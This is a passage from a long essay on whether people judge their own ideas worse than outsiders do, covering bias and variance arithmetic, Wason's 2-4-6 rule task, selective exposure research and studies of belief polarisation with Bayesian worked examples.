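Bias here is how far off the estimates are on average, and variance is how much they scatter around their own average. Hahn and Harris illustrate this with estimates of how common a disease is. If a doctor examines five people and finds none has it, the standard unbiased estimate is 0%. A Bayesian who started with no idea how common it was would estimate one in seven, or about 14%. The Bayesian method is biased, but its squared error, averaged over all possible rates, is about 0.024, compared with 0.033 for the unbiased method.

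The same arithmetic applies to people who judge ideas. Suppose an owner rates her ideas out of 100 and overrates them by 10 points on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 5. An outsider doesn't overrate the ideas on average, but he knows much less about them, so his random error has a standard deviation of 15. Her mean squared error is 10² + 5² = 125, and his is 0² + 15² = 225.

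Suppose that one of her ideas is 10 points better than another, and both people have to say which is better. Her overrating makes no difference, since it adds 10 points to both ideas. Only random error can mislead her. The standard deviation of the gap between two ratings is √2 times that of a single rating, or about 7.1 for her and 21.2 for him. The true gap of 10 points is 1.41 of her standard deviations and 0.47 of his. If the errors follow a normal distribution, she will be right about 92% of the time and he about 68%.

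The outsider does better at deciding whether an idea is good enough. If an idea falls 5 points below the bar, the owner will typically rate it 5 points above the bar and will pass it 84% of the time, while the outsider will pass it 37% of the time. But the outsider also turns down many good ideas, as the last row shows.

| Task | Owner | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 125 | 225 |
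| Correctly ranks two ideas 10 points apart | 92% | 68% |
| Passes an idea 5 points below the bar | 84% | 37% |
| Passes an idea 5 points above the bar | 99.9% | 63% |

Who judges better depends on the question. An owner with five ideas and time for one should probably trust her own ranking, and *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* proposes a method that relies on authors' rankings of their own work. An investor deciding whether to fund an idea has more reason to ask an outsider, unless turning down a good idea would be much worse than funding a bad one. Doctors who read mammograms face the same tradeoff. If they refer more women for further tests, they catch more cancers but also alarm more healthy women, so the best threshold depends on how common cancer is and how harmful each mistake is.

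If the investor knew that the owner overrates everything by 10 points, he could subtract 10 from each of her ratings. Her mean squared error would then fall to 25, and she would pass the idea that falls below the bar only 16% of the time.

All this depends on the example's assumptions. The example assumes that the owner has a third of the outsider's random error, which may be far too generous. If their random errors were equal, she would have no advantage. If she overrates her ideas by more than about 14 points, the outsider has the smaller mean squared error. The example also assumes that she overrates all her ideas equally and that the errors in the ratings are independent of one another.

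### What the other side can answer

People become one-sided even about positions they got by chance, which gives those who trust outsiders more a good reply to the argument from knowledge. In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a ballot proposition. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, and the rest learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it. Among those who knew from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Participants in both groups read the same information and had no special knowledge to justify the larger difference.

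Little and Nunnari also describe an experiment by Thaler (2024) that had a clear right answer. Participants first estimated a quantity by giving a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message, which might be false, that the truth was higher or lower than their estimate. By their own estimate both messages were equally plausible, so they had no reason to trust one more than the other. They still tended to put more trust in messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

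Little and Nunnari's experiment doesn't show that anybody's judgement became less accurate, because a vote on a ballot proposition has no correct answer. Its participants also argued for assigned positions, which is not the same as owning an idea. But most owners do have to argue for their ideas, to investors, reviewers or colleagues, and they know which side they are on before they look at the evidence.

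The assumption that an owner overrates all her ideas equally is also doubtful. The scientists Chamberlin described had a favourite among their ideas. Suppose an owner overrates her favourite by 25 points and another idea by 5, and the other idea is really 10 points better. On average she will rate the favourite 10 points higher, so she will choose correctly only 8% of the time, compared with 68% for the outsider. Subtracting the same number from all her ratings would not correct her ranking.

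Outsiders can also average their ratings, which reduces the random error that is their weakness in the example. If two outsiders rate an idea independently, the mean squared error of their average is 112.5, lower than the owner's 125. With nine outsiders it is 25, and they can rank two ideas as well as she can without overrating either. The owner can't do the same by rating her idea nine times, because she will overrate it every time. But the outsiders' mistakes have to be independent. If they all believe that devices of this kind never work, asking nine of them may be little better than asking one.

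## Whether testing ideas one-sidedly is a mistake

People who look mainly for evidence that fits their idea need not misjudge it, because a one-sided search can still turn up evidence that the idea is wrong, and is sometimes the quickest way to find it. Psychologists have studied one-sided search in two largely separate ways. Some ask people to discover a rule and record which cases they test. Others let people choose what to read about an opinion or decision of theirs, and count how often they choose material that supports it.

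### A rule about three numbers

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it. They wrote down their own sets of three numbers (triples), with a reason for each, and he told them whether each triple fitted. He asked them to use as few triples as they could and to announce a rule only when highly confident of it. If the rule was wrong, he told them so, and they continued until they got it right, gave up or reached 45 minutes.

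The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six of the 29 students (21%) got it right at their first announcement. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced anything. Of those 22, 15 had not tried any triple that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. They had also tried fewer triples before announcing, 3.7 on average, compared with 8 for the six who were right.

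One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, then announced that each number is two more than the last. When Wason said this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. She next announced that the gaps are equal, and then that the same number is added each time, which is much the same idea. After trying 1-4-9, she got the rule on her fifth announcement, 17 minutes after starting. Three students repeated a wrong rule in different words and seemed to think it was new. Wason compared them to people who believe in magic and, when a spell fails, suppose they mispronounced it.

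Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when the situation does not look scientific. He thought they should try to prove their hypotheses false, as the philosopher Karl Popper recommended to scientists. He believed this took more than intelligence, because people also had to put up with disappointing results. He was fairly lenient towards the 13 students who announced only one wrong rule. They may have assumed that just one rule could fit 2-4-6, and ten of them got it right at their next announcement. He was harsher about the nine who announced two or more wrong rules and seemed unable or unwilling to test them.

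### When a positive test can refute an idea

Every triple that goes up in twos also goes up, so no triple that fitted the students' favourite hypothesis could get a "no". Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that this is only one of several ways a hypothesis can relate to the truth. Suppose the rule had been "consecutive even numbers". A positive test such as 1-3-5 would have got a "no", showing a student who guessed "going up in twos" that the guess was too broad. No negative test could have shown this, because every triple that doesn't go up in twos would have got a "no", as the student expected.

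Often the hypothesis and the truth only partly overlap. A manufacturer may think that television commercials sell her products when humour is what really works. She could then find out she was wrong by running either a serious television commercial, which would fail, or a funny magazine advertisement, which would succeed.

Suppose that 10 of 100 items fit the true rule, 10 fit the hypothesis, and 5 fit both. A positive test picks one of the 10 items that fit the hypothesis, and it refutes the hypothesis if the item doesn't fit the rule. Five of the 10 don't, so the chance is 50%. A negative test picks one of the 90 items that don't fit the hypothesis, and it refutes the hypothesis if the item fits the rule. Five of the 90 do, so the chance is about 6%. Someone who picks items at random, without repeats, will need on average about two positive tests or about fifteen negative ones to find out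 that the hypothesis is wrong.

Each tester has five mistakes to find, but the negative tester has to search nine times as many items. More generally, if the rule and the hypothesis each cover a share *t* of the items, a negative test is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as likely to refute the hypothesis as a positive test is. Positive tests are therefore more likely to refute it whenever *t* is less than half. The table shows three other cases.

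| Situation (100 items) | Fit the rule | Fit the hypothesis | Fit both | Positive test refutes | Negative test refutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They partly overlap | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5/10 = 50% | 5/90 = 6% |
| Hypothesis lies inside the rule | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40/90 = 44% |
| Hypothesis is broader than the rule | 10 | 50 | 10 | 40/50 = 80% | 0 |
| Both cover most items | 80 | 80 | 70 | 10/80 = 13% | 10/20 = 50% |

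Klayman and Ha argue that the partly overlapping case is the usual one. People mostly want to predict uncommon things, such as who will develop schizophrenia, and they put little faith in a hypothesis that covers far too many cases or far too few. If 80% of people had some disease, researchers would probably start asking what made the rest immune, and would be studying a minority again. Even the rule in the number task, that the numbers go up, fits only about one triple in six. The students missed it because their guesses covered a tiny part of that sixth.

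A positive test can also find a case that the hypothesis wrongly includes, while a negative test can find one that it wrongly leaves out. A personnel director who most wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should therefore check on those she judged competent. During an outbreak of a dangerous disease, it is more important to recheck the people who tested negative.

This matters for owners because people usually accuse them of claiming too much. Suppose an inventor says that her filter cleans water from any river. If it fails on some rivers, she can discover this only by testing river water, which is a positive test. Testing seawater might show that she had claimed too little. She could still go wrong by testing only the cleanest rivers or explaining away a bad result, but testing cases where she expects success is the right way to find out whether she has exaggerated.

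People who follow what Klayman and Ha call the *positive test strategy* also examine known cases of the effect to see whether their hypothesis covers them. Meteorologists with a theory of tornadoes can go where the theory predicts one, and can also go where one has struck and check whether the predicted conditions were there. In the example with 5 overlapping items, the hypothesis misses 5 of the 10 items that fit the rule. Checking one of those 10 therefore has a 50% chance of exposing this kind of mistake, compared with 6% for a negative test. The students looking for the number rule couldn't do this, because they had only one known example, 2-4-6, and had to make up all the others.

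### How much a passed test is worth

A test that cannot refute a hypothesis cannot support it either. Suppose someone gives her hypothesis a 20% chance of being right and expects a positive test to refute it half of the time. If the hypothesis passes, Bayes' rule raises its probability to 0.2/0.5, or 40%. Now suppose she expects a negative test to refute it only once in 18 tries. Passing that test raises the probability from 20% to 0.2/(17/18), or about 21%. So positive tests can be better for gathering support as well as for finding mistakes, because a hypothesis gains more from passing a test that was more likely to refute it. Klayman and Ha show that much the same holds when results are unreliable and a single failure doesn't rule out the hypothesis.

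In the number task, a yes to 8-10-12 was no more informative than Hans's correct answers, because "going up in twos" and "going up" both predicted it. Nickerson says many participants took such answers as strong confirmation when logically they were weak confirmation or none at all. This seems a better criticism of the students than that they sought confirmation. Many asked a reasonable question three or four times and then said they were highly confident.

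People made a similar mistake when they interviewed strangers who might be extroverts. They often asked what the stranger would do to liven up a party. Introverts answer this much as extroverts do, because the question assumes they want to liven things up. According to Klayman and Ha, the problem is that the answer reveals so little, which needn't be true of a positive test. In later experiments, people chose better questions when they were available. They asked a suspected introvert "Are you shy?", which is still a positive test because they expected the answer to be yes.

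Positive testing can do more harm when people act on their ideas while they test them. A university admissions panel accepts applicants who meet its criteria and sees how well they do, but it seldom learns how well the rejected ones would have done. It could turn away good students for years without any sign that its criteria were too narrow. An owner who uses her device only where she expects it to work is in the same position, but so is an investor who follows only the companies he funded.

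### What the tester expects

An experimenter cannot tell from a triple alone why a participant chose it. The psychologist Wetherick made this objection in 1962, and Nickerson gives an example. A participant who tries 3-5-7 may be trying to support "going up in twos" or to rule out "even numbers". Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, describe a strategy that an experimenter could easily mistake for bias. A student who suspects that the rule is "even numbers" temporarily assumes that it is "odd numbers" and tries 3-5-7. The triple fits the hypothesis the student has just stated, so it looks like an attempt to confirm, but a yes would refute the student's original hypothesis.

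To tell whether someone is trying to confirm a guess, a researcher has to know what answer the person expects. Cowley and Byrne (2005), in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, illustrate this with a participant who guesses "even numbers ascending in twos". He expects the answer to support his guess if he makes a positive test, such as 8-10-12, and expects a yes, or a negative test, such as 23-25-27, and expects a no. He expects the answer to refute his guess if he tries 5-10-15 and expects a yes, or 24-26-28 and expects a no.

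They use these distinctions to report an experiment that the psychologist Poletiek published in 1996. Participants had to make their best guess about the 2-4-6 rule. Poletiek asked some to test the guess, some to confirm it, and some to test it in a way that would get it rejected. Among those asked to test, 86% of the tests were positive ones that the participant expected to support the guess, and none were negative ones that the participant expected to refute it. Among those asked to confirm, the figures were 80% and 3%. Those trying to get their guess rejected did test differently, and 54% of their tests were negative, but they expected these tests to support the guess. Another 32% were positive tests that they also expected to support it, so they expected 86% of their attempts at refutation to fail.

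It makes sense for people to expect their own guesses to pass, even though it looks stubborn. A person's best guess is the rule she thinks most likely. If she guessed that the numbers go up in twos but expected 5-10-15 to get a yes, she would already doubt her guess and would have made a different one. She can choose a test that would expose her guess if it were wrong, but she can't sincerely predict that it will. This difficulty doesn't arise with someone else's guess, and Cowley and Byrne found that people readily tried to refute one when they knew it was false. So someone who expects her idea to pass every test may still be testing it well.

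Telling people to look for refutations may still help, because a negative test can refute a guess that is too narrow, whatever the tester expected. In *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (1984), participants told to seek disconfirmation solved the problem significantly more often than those told to confirm or given no instructions. The participants who sought disconfirmation were the first people working alone to benefit from such advice on this task. The experimenters did not say whether a guess was right until the end, so participants could not check a rule by announcing it. A 1987 experiment by Gorman and colleagues found no benefit from the advice on the original task, but a benefit when people were asked to find two rules.

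### Thinking of a rival rule

Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) report in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* that the two-rule version was the most successful aid to the task they found in earlier research. Experimenters call the triples that go up DAX and all the others MED, and ask participants to discover both rules. Klayman and Ha note that people given this version make even fewer negative tests than usual. They do better because they make positive tests of each rule, and a triple they expect to be MED is also one they expect not to be DAX. About 75% of people solved the task when the first example of MED was 6-4-2, compared with about 20% when it was 4-4-4 and 34% when it was 9-8-1. Of the three, 6-4-2 is the only one that differs from 2-4-6 just in direction.

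Another variation changes the rule rather than how people test their guesses. Rossi and colleagues made the rule "decreasing numbers" and told participants that 2-4-6 *broke* it. Many guessed something like "ascending odd numbers", tried 3-5-7 and were told that it broke the rule too. More than half went on to find the rule at their first attempt. They didn't need negative tests, because no triple fit both their guess and the rule, so any positive test could refute the guess.

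Branchini and colleagues tested whether people could learn to come up with alternatives themselves. They divided 180 volunteers from psychology classes into three groups of 60 and gave everyone three attempts at announcing the original rule. One group practised on a set of shapes, naming a property, writing down its opposite and using the opposite to make a new example to test. Another group practised naming properties and making examples from those. The third had no training. In the end, 78% of the people who had practised with opposites found the rule, compared with 38% of those who had practised without opposites and 37% of those with no training.

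The group that practised opposites did better than the untrained group even though they tried fewer triples before each attempt. They tried descending triples more often and sooner, but it is not obvious why this would have helped. A triple such as 6-4-2 gets a no, which "going up in twos" also predicts, so the answer cannot refute that rule. A triple with uneven gaps can, but the group tried no more of those than the others did. The most likely explanation is that descending triples made people notice that direction might matter, so they thought of "going up" as a possible rule.

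If that is right, much of what psychologists took for a bias in testing was a failure to think of the alternative worth testing. That fits Chamberlin's advice to scientists to consider several hypotheses at once. An outsider could help a great deal by suggesting a rival explanation, even if they were no better than the idea's owner at judging between the two.

Participants in these experiments had come up with their hypotheses only minutes earlier, and had not staked money or a reputation on "going up in twos". Snyder's interviewers tested hypotheses they had been given about strangers in much the same way. So the number task shows a general habit of testing that people are likely to apply to others' ideas too. It can't show that people choose worse tests for their own ideas than outsiders would, because nobody in the usual version tests anyone else's guess.

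### Choosing agreeable information

Reading only one side of a question is harder to defend than positive testing. A positive test can support or contradict an idea, but someone who picks an article by its title usually knows which side it will take. For this reason, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues left out studies of positive testing from *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, their 2009 meta-analysis of selective exposure, which covered 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people state an opinion or make a decision, then choose from a list of articles, half of which support them.

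On average people preferred the side they agreed with, and the difference between the two averages was about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.36). Hart and colleagues translate this into odds of nearly two to one. At those odds, about 66 people in 100 would choose an article they agreed with over one they disagreed with.

The results varied much more than chance would produce. Groups ranged from a strong preference for information that contradicted their views (*d* = −1.50) to a much stronger one for information that supported them (*d* = 3.32). The table shows some of the circumstances that affected the results.

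| Circumstances | Average preference for agreeable information (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Agreeable information was more useful for the task | 0.54 |
| Both sides were equally useful | 0.38 |
| Disagreeable information was more useful | −0.39 |
| The issue touched on people's values | 0.51 |
| It did not | 0.24 |
| People had low confidence in their view | 0.45 |
| People had high confidence in it | 0.23 |
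| Closed-minded people | 0.69 |
| Open-minded people | 0.11 |

People who expected to debate an issue, for example, had a reason to study their opponents' arguments. The reversal in such cases suggests that people can look for arguments against their own side when doing so helps them. But this result is based on only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis, and the figures for open- and closed-minded people come from six groups each.

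Hart and colleagues also found that commitment to a view strengthened the preference for agreeable information, while confidence weakened it. Someone who has put years into an idea but privately doubts it may therefore be the least willing to read criticism of it. The preference was about as strong when the issue affected people's own lives (0.39) as when it didn't (0.35), so these results give no reason to expect that an inventor with her savings at risk will search more evenly.

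Even people who read the other side may choose the weakest version of it. In a 1969 experiment by Lowin, participants preferred articles that supported their views when the sources seemed good (*d* of 0.52 and 0.64 in two groups). When the sources seemed poor, they preferred opposing articles (−0.50 and −0.18), presumably because these would be easy to refute. A researcher who only counted how many opposing articles people read would have mistaken this for open-mindedness.

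Journals might have been less willing to publish studies that found no preference, which would make the average too high. To check, Hart and colleagues plotted each result against its sample size. Missing small studies with small effects would have left a gap in the plot, but there was none, and the overall distribution of results also looked normal. Dissertations and theses showed a much larger preference than journal articles (1.00 against 0.35), the opposite of what one would expect if journals were rejecting weak results. But this comparison is weak reassurance, because only seven groups came from dissertations and theses, while 93% of all the groups came from journals.

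The studies are also old. The search for them ended in February 2008, and half of the groups come from work published by 1981. The average therefore mostly describes people choosing articles from a short list in a laboratory, and may be a poor guide to how people search online.

### Whose opinions these were

Few of the participants in this research had come up with an idea themselves. In 65% of the groups, participants started from something they had done or decided, such as smoking or extending a manager's contract. The other groups started from an attitude or belief, often about a public issue such as abortion, where millions of others share their opinion. Choosing to read one's own side on abortion is a kind of myside bias, but nobody owns that opinion the way an inventor owns a device.

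Some of the studies come closer. In a 1978 experiment by Frey and Wicklund, participants wrote out random numbers, some by choice and others because they had to. The groups who had chosen the task preferred agreeable information about it, with *d* between 0.50 and 1.53, while *d* for the groups who had no choice ranged from −0.40 to 0.47. So a free decision probably makes people more protective of what they decided, even when the task is dull, but the experiment didn't test how people treat ideas they came up with themselves.

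Other experiments in the collection compared people deciding for themselves with people advising somebody else. In two experiments by Jonas and Frey, the deciders preferred agreeable information in all three groups (0.24 to 0.63), while the advisers had hardly any preference (−0.13 to 0.10). This is good but limited evidence that outsiders are less biased. In a later experiment by Jonas and colleagues, the advisers' preference depended on how much power they had. People deciding for themselves had a preference of 2.24, and advisers who only made a recommendation had one of 0.76. Advisers whose decision was binding had one of 2.76, more than the people deciding for themselves. In a second experiment, advisers with the power to decide had a preference of −0.81 in one group and 1.14 in another, so the pattern is far from settled. Still, a committee that takes a decision away from an owner may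 start protecting the decision as its own.

### What would show that a search was faulty

Hart and colleagues combined measures of what people chose or wanted to read, which don't show how good their resulting opinions were. Skipping an article about the opposing case may do much less harm to a reader who already knows that case than to one who has never heard it.

Hahn and Harris require that some other usable procedure do better, which is a sensible standard for judging a search. Practising opposites meets that standard in the number task, since people ran fewer tests and solved the task twice as often. But Wason deliberately chose a rule that would defeat people who made only positive tests, and making only positive tests worked well for most of Rossi's participants. Hahn and Harris also require that people go wrong across a wide range of situations, which one puzzle can't show.

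For people's own ideas, an experiment would have to separate gathering evidence from judging it. Suppose each owner gathers twenty pieces of evidence about her idea, and an outsider gathers twenty about the same idea. New judges unconnected to either then see one of the two sets and state the probability that the idea will work. Once the outcomes are known, the researcher calculates each judge's Brier score.

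If judges who saw the owners' evidence make worse forecasts than judges who saw the other set, the owners searched badly. If both groups of judges do equally well, but the owners do worse than judges who saw the same evidence, the owners weighed it badly. The owners' evidence might even lead to better forecasts, because owners know where their ideas are likely to fail. The researcher would have to tell the judges how each set was gathered, since twenty successes mean much less if somebody picked them out of a hundred trials.

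## Whether people fail to revise their beliefs when evidence goes against them

People who search well for evidence still have to revise their beliefs when it goes against them. Many psychologists have suspected that people instead become more convinced, and they usually cite an experiment on capital punishment. Its finding that people are harder on studies they disagree with has held up well, but its finding that reading the same facts drives opponents further apart has not.

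### The capital punishment experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and invited back 48 with firm, consistent views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that capital punishment deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method couldn't explain why each side preferred a different study.

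The students first saw a card with only a study's result and rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how far it had changed their views. Then they read how the researchers had done the study, what critics said about it and how the researchers replied. They rated the study, wrote an essay explaining their rating and reported again how far their views had changed. Then they did the same for the other study.

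The political scientists Guess and Coppock repeated this procedure online with 118 people in 2014 and reported the results in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018). The table gives average ratings from both experiments, taken from their online appendix.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
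| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reported change in support for capital punishment | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Both times, each side thought the study it agreed with was the better one and said its own view had become stronger. The reported changes were larger in 2014, perhaps partly because people answered with online sliders.

In the 1979 experiment, both supporters and opponents reported moving towards each study's finding after seeing only the cards. Supporters reported a change of +1.3 after the study that found deterrence and −0.7 after the one that found none, and opponents reported +0.4 and −0.9. But after they had read the criticisms and written their essays, supporters said that the study that found no deterrence had made them more supportive (+0.7), and opponents said that the study that found deterrence had made them more opposed (−0.9). Finding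 fault with a study seems to have strengthened their convictions more than reading its result did.

### Reported change and measured change

Lord and colleagues relied on the students' own reports of how far their opinions had moved. These reports can mislead, because someone who has just written an essay attacking a study may feel surer of her opinion but still give the same answer when asked for it again.

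Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, tested how general the effect was in four studies. People again reported moving apart on capital punishment, especially if their views were extreme, but measurements of their opinions before and after showed no polarisation. On affirmative action, people did not report moving apart. The researchers expected people who said they had become more extreme to write particularly strong essays afterwards, but they didn't.

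Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who start out neutral and end up with a moderate opinion. They counted only the first kind of change as genuine polarisation, and found that it happened, but infrequently. They also concluded that people's views change in such experiments because they think about the subject, whether or not they see any new evidence.

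According to Guess and Coppock's appendix, no replication that measured opinions directly has found polarisation. But the direct measure has a weakness too, because the people most likely to become more extreme have the least room to show it. Someone who starts at 7 on a 7-point scale can't go any higher. The political scientists Taber and Lodge raised this problem in 2006, after giving students impassioned arguments from real interest groups on gun control and affirmative action. Many of the students with strong opinions reported even stronger ones afterwards.

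Guess and Coppock's more basic objection is that the 1979 experiment had no control group. All the students read the same mixed evidence, so we can't know what they would have thought after reading something else. If Kuhn and Lao are right, thinking about capital punishment for an hour might have had the same effect, even if the students had read no studies.

They therefore randomly assigned people different evidence. Each participant read two reports, each of which found that capital punishment reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the data showed no pattern. According to the later *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, there were 686 participants, nearly all of them clear supporters or opponents of capital punishment. Supporters who read two reports against deterrence ended up believing in it about one point less, on a 7-point scale, than supporters who read two in favour. The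 gap among opponents was almost the same size.

Support for the death penalty itself changed less, by 0.68 points among supporters and a statistically insignificant 0.23 among opponents. This need not be stubbornness, since someone who thinks it is wrong for a state to kill prisoners has no reason to change her mind on learning that executions deter murder.

Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments, one with videos about the minimum wage and one with a made-up study of gun control. The gun control experiment began about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando and used a representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Opinions hardly moved. The clearest change was among people who favoured stricter laws, who became 7 or 8 percentage points less likely to support them after reading evidence against them. In all, 23 of the 24 effects that Guess and Coppock estimated were in the direction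 of the evidence. They acknowledge that an average can still hide a few people who moved the other way.

### When people do move the wrong way

A related worry is the *backfire effect*, in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. Nyhan and Reifler reported it in 2010, after some people who read a correction to a mock news story about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became surer of the false claim. Guess and Coppock note that Wood and Porter ran 36 versions of that experiment on a range of issues and found backfire in only one. When Wood and Porter published their work in 2019, they had tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people without reproducing the effect.

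Perhaps the issues in these experiments did not matter enough to the people reading about them. To address this, Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked participants which issues they cared about most deeply and had a language model, GPT-3, write arguments about those issues. In the first two of their five experiments, participants read arguments for and against their position. Their opinions did not become stronger, and in one experiment participants became slightly less certain. In the third, participants read a whole paragraph against their position and became more moderate.

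Velez and Liu then had the model write vitriolic attacks, and people did become more extreme. This might have been because the researchers had also switched to new measures of opinion that left more room at the top of the scale. In the last experiment, they used the new measures for everyone and randomly assigned people to a civil argument, a vitriolic one or an unrelated text. People's opinions grew stronger only after the vitriolic argument. So contempt can strengthen people's opinions when ordinary disagreement doesn't. An inventor whose critic calls her a fool may hold on to her idea more firmly for reasons that have little to do with how she weighs evidence.

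Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2025), in *When the Shot Backfires*, found that some people's beliefs moved away from the evidence even when nobody insulted them. In two experiments, 1,576 people read summaries of studies on violent video games. Each participant's summaries either all reported that the games increase aggression or all reported no effect. The researchers measured beliefs before and after the reading with a task that disguised its purpose, to avoid hinting at the expected answer. People who rarely or never played such games moved towards whatever the studies found. Heavy players still believed that the games do not increase aggression. The heaviest players, after reading that the games are harmful, came to believe that they make people *less* aggressive.

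In earlier experiments, people given one-sided evidence on subjects such as gun control and acupuncture had shifted their beliefs toward it. Seetahul and Greitemeyer suspect that those participants had too little at stake. The acupuncture study, for example, had excluded anyone treated in the previous ten years. Their own experiments suggest that a personal stake matters a good deal, but they could not assign people to years of gaming, and heavy players may differ from others in many ways. Heavy players also know from experience whether games have made them or their friends violent. That could justify ignoring a few studies, but it's harder to see how it could justify shifting their beliefs in the opposite direction.

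### How a fair judge can rate unfavourable studies lower

The finding that still holds is that people think less of studies that contradict their beliefs. Hahn and Harris argued that this can be reasonable, because what a source reports is evidence of how reliable it is.

Suppose a woman is 80% sure that capital punishment deters murder. She thinks any study has an even chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one gets it half the time. In 1,000 such cases, she would expect the study to be sound in 500 and the claim to be true in 800.

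| | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound study, unfavourable result | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Unsound study, unfavourable result | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Sound study, favourable result | 360 | 10 | 370 |
| Unsound study, favourable result | 200 | 50 | 250 |

There are 380 unfavourable results, and the claim is true in 240 of those cases, so an unfavourable study should lower her belief from 80% to about 63%. But only 130 of the 380 studies are sound, so she should also give the study only a 34% chance of being sound. If the result had been favourable, she should have put that chance at 60% (370 out of 620) and raised her belief to about 90%. She started with the same opinion of both studies, and the results alone are enough to make her rate the unfavourable one much lower.

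If she reads one study of each kind, the results cancel out:

(0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.8

She is still at 80%, but now gives the favourable study a 55% chance of being sound and the unfavourable one 26%. A sceptic who starts at 20% will rate the two studies the other way round and stay at 20%. They disagree sharply about which study is sound, as the Stanford students did, but their beliefs are no further apart than before. The same reasoning could, up to a point, excuse a reviewer who marks down a paper for reaching a surprising result.

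Having given the unfavourable study only a 34% chance of being sound, she could easily make the mistake of discounting its result accordingly. She used her belief that the claim is probably true to reach that figure, so discounting the result again counts that belief twice. If she makes this mistake, the unfavourable study lowers her belief from 80% to only about 70%. If she makes it with one study of each kind, judging both by her opening belief, she rises from 80% to about 87%, and a sceptic who does the same falls from 20% to about 13%. They have polarised, though each could give a sensible-sounding reason for every step. Something like this may happen when people criticise a study at length before deciding how much it has changed their minds, but none of these experiments tested that.

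### What polarisation needs

People who disagree can also move further apart on the same evidence without making a mistake, but only if they differ about more than the claim itself. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when this can happen, using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what influences what, with probabilities attached. Two ideal reasoners who disagree should sometimes both become more confident and sometimes both become less so, depending on how the evidence is connected to the claim and to their other beliefs. Their earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, found by simulation that polarisation was relatively common among the networks they considered.

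The economists Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, are more specific about mixed evidence. In their model, someone hears how accurate a source is supposed to be but doesn't completely believe it, and has an alternative theory of where its reports come from. The probability she gives to a report is

trust × (its probability if the source is as described) + (1 − trust) × (its probability on the alternative theory)

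and she then applies Bayes' rule as usual. In the example, trust was 0.5 and the alternative theory was a coin toss, so the chance of a favourable result if the claim was true was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Now suppose she suspects that unsound studies are slanted against her, and come out unfavourable 70% of the time whatever the truth is. Then the chance of a favourable result is 60% if the claim is true (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) and 20% if it is false (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3). One result each way is more likely if the claim is true (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24) than if it is false (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), so her belief should rise from 80% to about 86%. Because she expected unsound studies to go against her, one favourable study out of two is more than she would have predicted if the claim were false. A sceptic with the opposite suspicion should go from 20% to about 14%.

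Noor and Yang prove that, in their model, the same mixed evidence can make both sides more confident in their views only if the alternative theory depends on what a person already believes. If the supporter and the sceptic both thought unsound studies were slanted against capital punishment, they would both become more confident that it works. So whether their polarisation was reasonable depends on whether they had good grounds for their different suspicions. An inventor who thinks reviewers are biased against newcomers may be right, but if she thinks so only because they rejected her device, she has no independent reason to discount what they say.

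If people distrust a report enough, they can take it as evidence against the claim it supports. Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, fitted Bayesian networks to people's beliefs about climate change before and after they read scientific information. According to *Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment*, the information made liberals believe in climate change more strongly and conservatives disbelieve in it more strongly. The conservatives thought that the information was fraudulent, and that people with a true claim wouldn't need fraud to support it. The heaviest gamers might have reasoned the same way about researchers who say that games are harmful.

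People seem able to adjust for a source's bias. In an experiment in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (2025), testimony from possibly biased sources persuaded people more when it went against the source's bias. A Bayesian model predicted the average opinions to within 10 points on a 100-point scale, and usually to within 5. The participants were good at judging how much weight to give a biased source's testimony, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would be as good at deciding who is biased when they dislike the message.

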